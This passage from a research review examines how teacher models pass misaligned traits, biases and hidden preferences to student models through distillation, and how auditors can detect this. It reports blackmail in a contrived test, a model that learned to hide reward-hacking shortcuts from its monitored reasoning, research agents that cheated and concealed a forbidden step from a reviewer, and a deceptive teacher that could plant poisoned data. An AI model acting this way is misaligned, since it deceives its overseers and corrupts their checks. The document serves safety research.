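| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Llama-2 student hardly changed until its teacher complied with nearly everything, while the Qwen2.5 student became less safe at every step from 0.10 onwards. The last two rows also show a weakness of judging a teacher by its behaviour. As the change grew from 0.20 to 0.25, the Qwen2.5 teacher's rate rose by only 9 points, because it was already close to 100%, but the student's rose by 19. Two teachers that look almost equally bad in a test can thus have quite different effects on a student. (At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's test answers were garbled, so that row is less reliable.)

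The teacher's effect also depends on its share of the data. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's answers to the same questions. Replacing a quarter of them removed about half of the teacher's effect on both students. Replacing half left no detectable effect on Qwen2.5-7B, and replacing three-quarters left none on Granite.

More data from the teacher strengthens a harmless preference in the student, but most of the effect comes early. In on-policy distillation between copies of the same model, Tang and colleagues found that after training on about 5,000 of its own answers, every student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a matched control. The median rise was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. With further training, it peaked at 16 to 43 points, after 20,000 to 60,000 answers.

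When something in the prompt marks the bad data, mixing in clean data can instead strengthen the bad data's effect, as it did with the number lists written for Michael. Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of this. They trained a student on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for a task, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the student's answers under that prompt were misaligned. The rate was 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt.

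### Repair by an aligned teacher

Askin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using the original model as an aligned teacher for misaligned students, with the same everyday prompts. All three training methods brought the students close to the original model's behaviour. In tests on medical and financial questions, off-policy distillation cut the rate of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% for Qwen3-14B.

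The repair worked even when the training text was harmful. When the student matched the aligned teacher's probabilities on 800 of the bad answers that had originally made it misaligned, the misalignment rate fell to 3.3% for Llama and 0.4% for Qwen3-14B. At each point in a bad answer, the aligned teacher gave high probability to better continuations, and the student learned those probabilities instead of the answer's actual text.

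Misaligned teachers, by contrast, never made students as misaligned as themselves. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models are easier to realign than to misalign because they had extensive safety training before these experiments. They also suggest that the everyday prompts may transmit aligned behaviour better than misaligned behaviour. To explain why students fell short of their misaligned teachers, they point to the filter that removed visibly bad answers. The filter can't be the whole reason, because students also fell short in on-policy distillation without one, and adding one made almost no difference.

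Part of the asymmetry could come from how the judge's scores are counted. Suppose the original model's answer to a question scores 90 for alignment, the misaligned teacher's scores 20, and a student always moves 80% of the way to its teacher. A student that starts out aligned ends at 34, just above the cut-off of 30, so its answer doesn't count as misaligned. A student that starts out misaligned ends at 76, so its answer no longer counts as misaligned. Both students move 56 points, but only the aligned teacher would appear to have had any effect on the measured rates.

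Other experiments give the safety-training explanation some support. Konig and colleagues attribute Llama-2's resistance to stronger safety training. A Llama-2 teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests had less effect than a Qwen2.5 teacher that complied with 23%. But the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody varied their safety training.

Askin and colleagues did vary earlier training, in small models built from scratch on an artificial language. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% across models, gave every model the same alignment training, and then fine-tuned each one on misaligned answers to one task in one subject. For the hardest task, the rate of misaligned answers elsewhere rose from about 7% to 15% as the pretraining share grew. For the easiest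 task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Earlier training can affect how far misalignment spreads, but not for every task. The experiment had no teacher, so it tests the explanation only indirectly.

Tang and Yen's results give mixed support to the idea that good behaviour transfers more easily than bad. Their harm-accepting teacher had moved 26 points from the original model and their harm-avoiding teacher only 6. Compared with students of the original model, students that learned from the harm-accepting teacher's text took on 57% to 65% of its shift, while students that learned from the harm-avoiding teacher's text moved further than their teacher had. These results fit the idea, but when the teachers only scored answers, the harm-accepting teacher lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of avoiding harm by 7 points, and the harm-avoiding teacher raised it by only 0.3. Safety training may well explain some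 of the asymmetry, but a direct test would have to try teaching both harm acceptance and harm avoidance to a student with no safety training.

Ordinary safety training corrected students less reliably than an aligned teacher did. After distillation, Tang and Yen used DPO to train students on 5,000 general safety preferences. Qwen2.5-7B then avoided harm in 39.3% of cases if the harm-accepting teacher had taught it and 52.1% if the original model had, a gap nearly as large as before. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 safety responses was worse, and every student trained this way avoided harm in less than 8% of cases. For a bank that suspects its teacher, a model saved before the teacher was involved could be more useful than a general safety dataset, because the bank can use that model to reteach the student on the bank's own prompts.

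## Evidence from developers' training runs and from audits of teacher data

Researchers deliberately gave most of the misaligned teachers in these experiments their bad habits. Developers' training runs show what ordinary teachers pass on to their students, and what happens when a training signal goes wrong by accident.

### Which models teach which

Dong and colleagues describe how developers of recent model families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen train smaller versions on a larger model's answers, reasoning and records of agent work. In such cases, the teacher and student often come from the same laboratory. Olmo 3, an open model, had teachers from other developers. According to Google DeepMind, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

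Models have also begun to design the training itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Sonnet 5 design alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released version's scores on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Published training recipes for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data for alignment. These results suggest that a model in charge of a small, well-chosen dataset can change another model a great deal, though the ten scores don't measure alignment as a whole.

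In the main experiments, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for small models from other developers. The rules barred the agents from using their own answers as training data, and a monitor checked their code. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so a hidden aim in that model could have affected both the training methods and the monitoring.

None of these accounts gives the share of a leading model's training data that other models wrote or graded. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a teacher writes answers, seems to matter a lot for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* traces most of the model's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

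### Traits that followed the teacher

Google DeepMind looked for the origin of three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data.

The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the student learned from Olmo's original answers or from answers by Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The prompts were the same each time, so the difference came from the teacher. The distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

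The researchers then found the prompts relevant to each behavior. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Answers to the key prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's original answers | Yes |
| Olmo's original answers | Gemini's | No |
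| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

Deleting the key prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another teacher's removed the trait. A plausible reason is that after deletion the student still infers how to respond to those prompts from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas a replacement answer teaches it something else. The theory of trusted data predicts the same result, because honest examples protect a student where they contradict the teacher. A bank that found suspicious answers about retirees should therefore have its own advisers rewrite them rather than delete them.

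Google DeepMind counts the result as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights, which weakens that argument. Another possibility is that the remaining answers contained mild versions of the trait that the filter missed.

The student also blackmailed more often than its teacher, but it showed less date confusion. The blackmail result shows that a student can exceed its teacher's rate of bad behaviour, although students in Askin and colleagues' experiments never became as misaligned as their teachers.

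Evidence is mixed on whether students inherit a teacher's political censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched control questions, but its students were no more censored than the original American model. But *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes work by Conmy in which censorship did pass between models, even after text that obviously displayed it had been filtered out.

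Yu and colleagues taught financial reasoning, which may transmit less of a political trait than general conversation would. They work for a company that released the resulting models, so they had an interest in a reassuring answer. They also found that a model trained on its own outputs did as well as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model, so a bank might not need an outside teacher for some narrow tasks.

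### A penalty that taught silence

Scoring can go wrong as well as writing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally tied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

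| | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model learned to talk about shortcuts less while apparently taking more of them. If the signs in its solutions fairly measure how many it took, shortcuts it didn't mention became about four times as common ($1.26 \times 36.4/11.2 \approx 4.1$). In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

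A teacher that set out to deceive and controlled the scores could apply the same penalty, so in a similar run it could have at least as large an effect. For example, it could train the bank's adviser to stop mentioning the commission it earns on Alder while still recommending the fund. Anyone who relied on the adviser's written reasoning to catch bad advice would then think the adviser had improved.

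But the accident doesn't show how much further a deliberate teacher could go. Nobody chose this penalty for its effect on the student, adjusted it during training, or tried to hide it, and Google could find the effect by comparing two runs. A deceptive teacher might apply the penalty only to rare prompts, which would barely change the averages in the table. The accident also doesn't show how likely a model is to attempt this.

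### Deliberate steering by a deployed model

None of these accounts describes a deployed model deliberately steering its successor. They aren't a systematic survey of incidents, so a case may exist elsewhere. The closest examples are models that shaped another model's training because researchers asked them to, as Claude Sonnet 5 did.

In that project, Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or concealed a forbidden step from the reviewer. These agents had power over another model's training, but they apparently cheated to get a higher score, and nothing suggests that they were trying to pass on a goal of their own.

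*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which a Claude model, when instructed to, could write training data that passed safety screening and still made a small research model misaligned.

The lack of a reported case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders see little of the relevant data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

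Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied partly on claims that the model was weak at deception in complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. A teacher that is good at deception could distort the evidence for such claims. A developer can also look for the teacher's effect on the student without knowing the teacher's goals.

### A matched student as the control

The most direct method is to compare the student with a matched student, as Dong and colleagues do, but the result depends on which control teacher the matched student learns from. Suppose a student taught only by the bank's advisers recommends Alder to 10% of customers, a student of the suspect teacher to 30%, and a student of another model from the same family to 28%. Comparing the two models' students shows an influence of 2 percentage points, when the true figure is 20. A control teacher that shares the suspect's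 origin may share its bias, and the comparison then misses most of the influence the bank wanted to measure. Google DeepMind reduces this risk by using teachers from several developers.

Measuring rare behaviour this way takes many answers. If the teacher doubles the rate of invented guarantees from one in 10,000 answers to two in 10,000, the bank needs about 235,000 answers from each student for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that the test prompts don't contain, the bank won't detect it however many answers it collects.

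### Larger datasets give a clearer signal

The size of the training set affects what a matched control can detect. Dong and colleagues trained students on datasets of different sizes that had no visible link to the teacher's trait. With small datasets, the student often picked up a similar trait instead of the same one. For example, a teacher that liked tigers could produce a student that liked lions, and one that liked dolphins could produce a student that liked whales.

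A trait counted as standing out if it gained more, relative to the control student, than every alternative on a fixed list. The number of animal preferences that stood out rose from two of 16 with 1,000 examples to 14 with 40,000. For plants, it rose from two of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

When the researchers held the total at 60,000 training rows and varied only how many were distinct, more distinct examples gave a stronger signal, so longer training doesn't explain the effect. Each new example seems to carry a little more information about the teacher, which would also help explain why Zhao and Zhong so often saw a related trait gain more than the intended one.

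The effect also appeared with the teacher whose system prompt made it "evil". AI judges and human annotators agreed closely on how unsafe its students became:

| Student | Unsafe according to AI judges | Unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A bank that tested a teacher on a small sample could therefore see nothing, or see a harmless-looking preference for a fund similar to Alder, and then get a strong bias towards Alder from the full dataset. It should test a student trained on as much data as it plans to use. Some of the rarer preferences didn't follow this pattern and stayed flat or noisy at every dataset size.

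### Searching for the prompt behind the data

A matched student only reveals a trait that someone thinks to test for. SALVE, the method introduced in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instead searches for a description of the trait in the data itself. Suppose a hidden system prompt $s^*$ gave the teacher its preference. Keep the original model's weights fixed, put some other prompt $s$ in front of it, and measure how badly it predicts the teacher's answers. On average, the loss is

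$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big).$$

The divergence is zero when $s = s^*$ and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited data, the prompt that best explains the answers is therefore the one that produced them. Finding it is hard, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. SALVE gets close in three steps:

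1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 lists of numbers, in the form the model uses internally for words, and adjusts them until the model predicts the data well.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into ordinary sentences.
3. It builds the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 64 possible next sentences, tests each resulting prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

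Tests of the method used number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The table includes two of the eight rival methods. The loss is for lists that the search did not use, and the last column shows how often the model named the animal when given the recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Runs that named the animal | Loss | Model names the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's real prompt | – | 0.410 | 98% |
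| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 0.437 | 88% |
| LARGO, which also has the model put learned numbers into words | 7 of 20 | 0.449 | 38% |
| GBDA, which searches over words directly | 0 of 20 | 0.452 | 9% |
| The model's default prompt | – | 0.516 | 5% |

For the cat data, one recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats", though the data contained only numbers. GBDA's prompts fit the data almost as well as LARGO's, but they were largely gibberish and never named an animal. An auditor therefore can't rely on a low loss alone to identify the teacher's preference. The sentence-by-sentence search added little to the success rate, since a simpler version that wrote many complete prompts and kept the best one also succeeded in 18 of 20 runs.

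SALVE also worked on preference pairs that researchers had selected to agree with a hidden prompt. When they diluted the number lists with unrelated data, SALVE named the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student. It was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. This is a concern because a deceptive teacher would probably have acquired its aim in training, and there may be no short prompt that describes that aim.

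These 20 runs all used data with a hidden trait, so they measure how often SALVE misses a trait but not how often it raises a false alarm. To measure false alarms, a developer has to run the same search on data from ordinary teachers and count how often it reports a preference. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if few datasets carry a hidden trait. Suppose one dataset in 100 does, and the search flags 90% of those but also 5% of the clean ones. Only about 15% of the flagged datasets would carry a hidden trait. A matched student can help identify which ones do, because the search supplies a particular trait to test for.

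A search that finds nothing suspicious is also hard to interpret. The search minimises an average loss, so a prompt that explains the teacher's behaviour on one question in 10,000 scores almost no better than one that ignores it. It also helps to have the model that wrote the data. The theory assumes the search uses the model the teacher started from, which a bank that buys answers from a vendor may not have.

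Rosser and colleagues report that another method, GradDiff, can identify the hidden trait in the data from *Phantom Transfer*. Their test data came with a clean counterpart, which an auditor may not have.

When a student fails to learn a trait that its training data carries, small changes to the training can make it learn the trait. In some models, adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt had this effect, as did training only the part of the network that represents individual tokens. A developer that tests a dataset on one student and finds no effect should test again with a different training method.

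### Effects that appear only in combination

Even a perfect test of one dataset can miss the effect it has when combined with others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude this in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* from experiments such as the one in which a student answered Michael in German only after training on both bad and clean number lists.

Adding up the separate effects would give a prediction of zero for the mixture. To find the effect, a developer has to train on the full mixture, then retrain with one dataset removed at a time. For ten datasets this takes 11 training runs, while testing every possible combination would take 1,024. But removing either the bad lists or the clean ones would stop the German, so the developer can't tell from this comparison which set is to blame.

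Removing one dataset at a time can also miss a bias that several datasets share. If two vendors use the same teacher, the student may still learn the bias from one vendor's data after the developer removes the other's. Similarly, when Google DeepMind deleted the key prompts, Gemini's remaining answers still passed on the bias. The developer should therefore group the data by the model that wrote it and replace each group with another teacher's answers to the same prompts. This requires a record of which model wrote, selected or scored each example.
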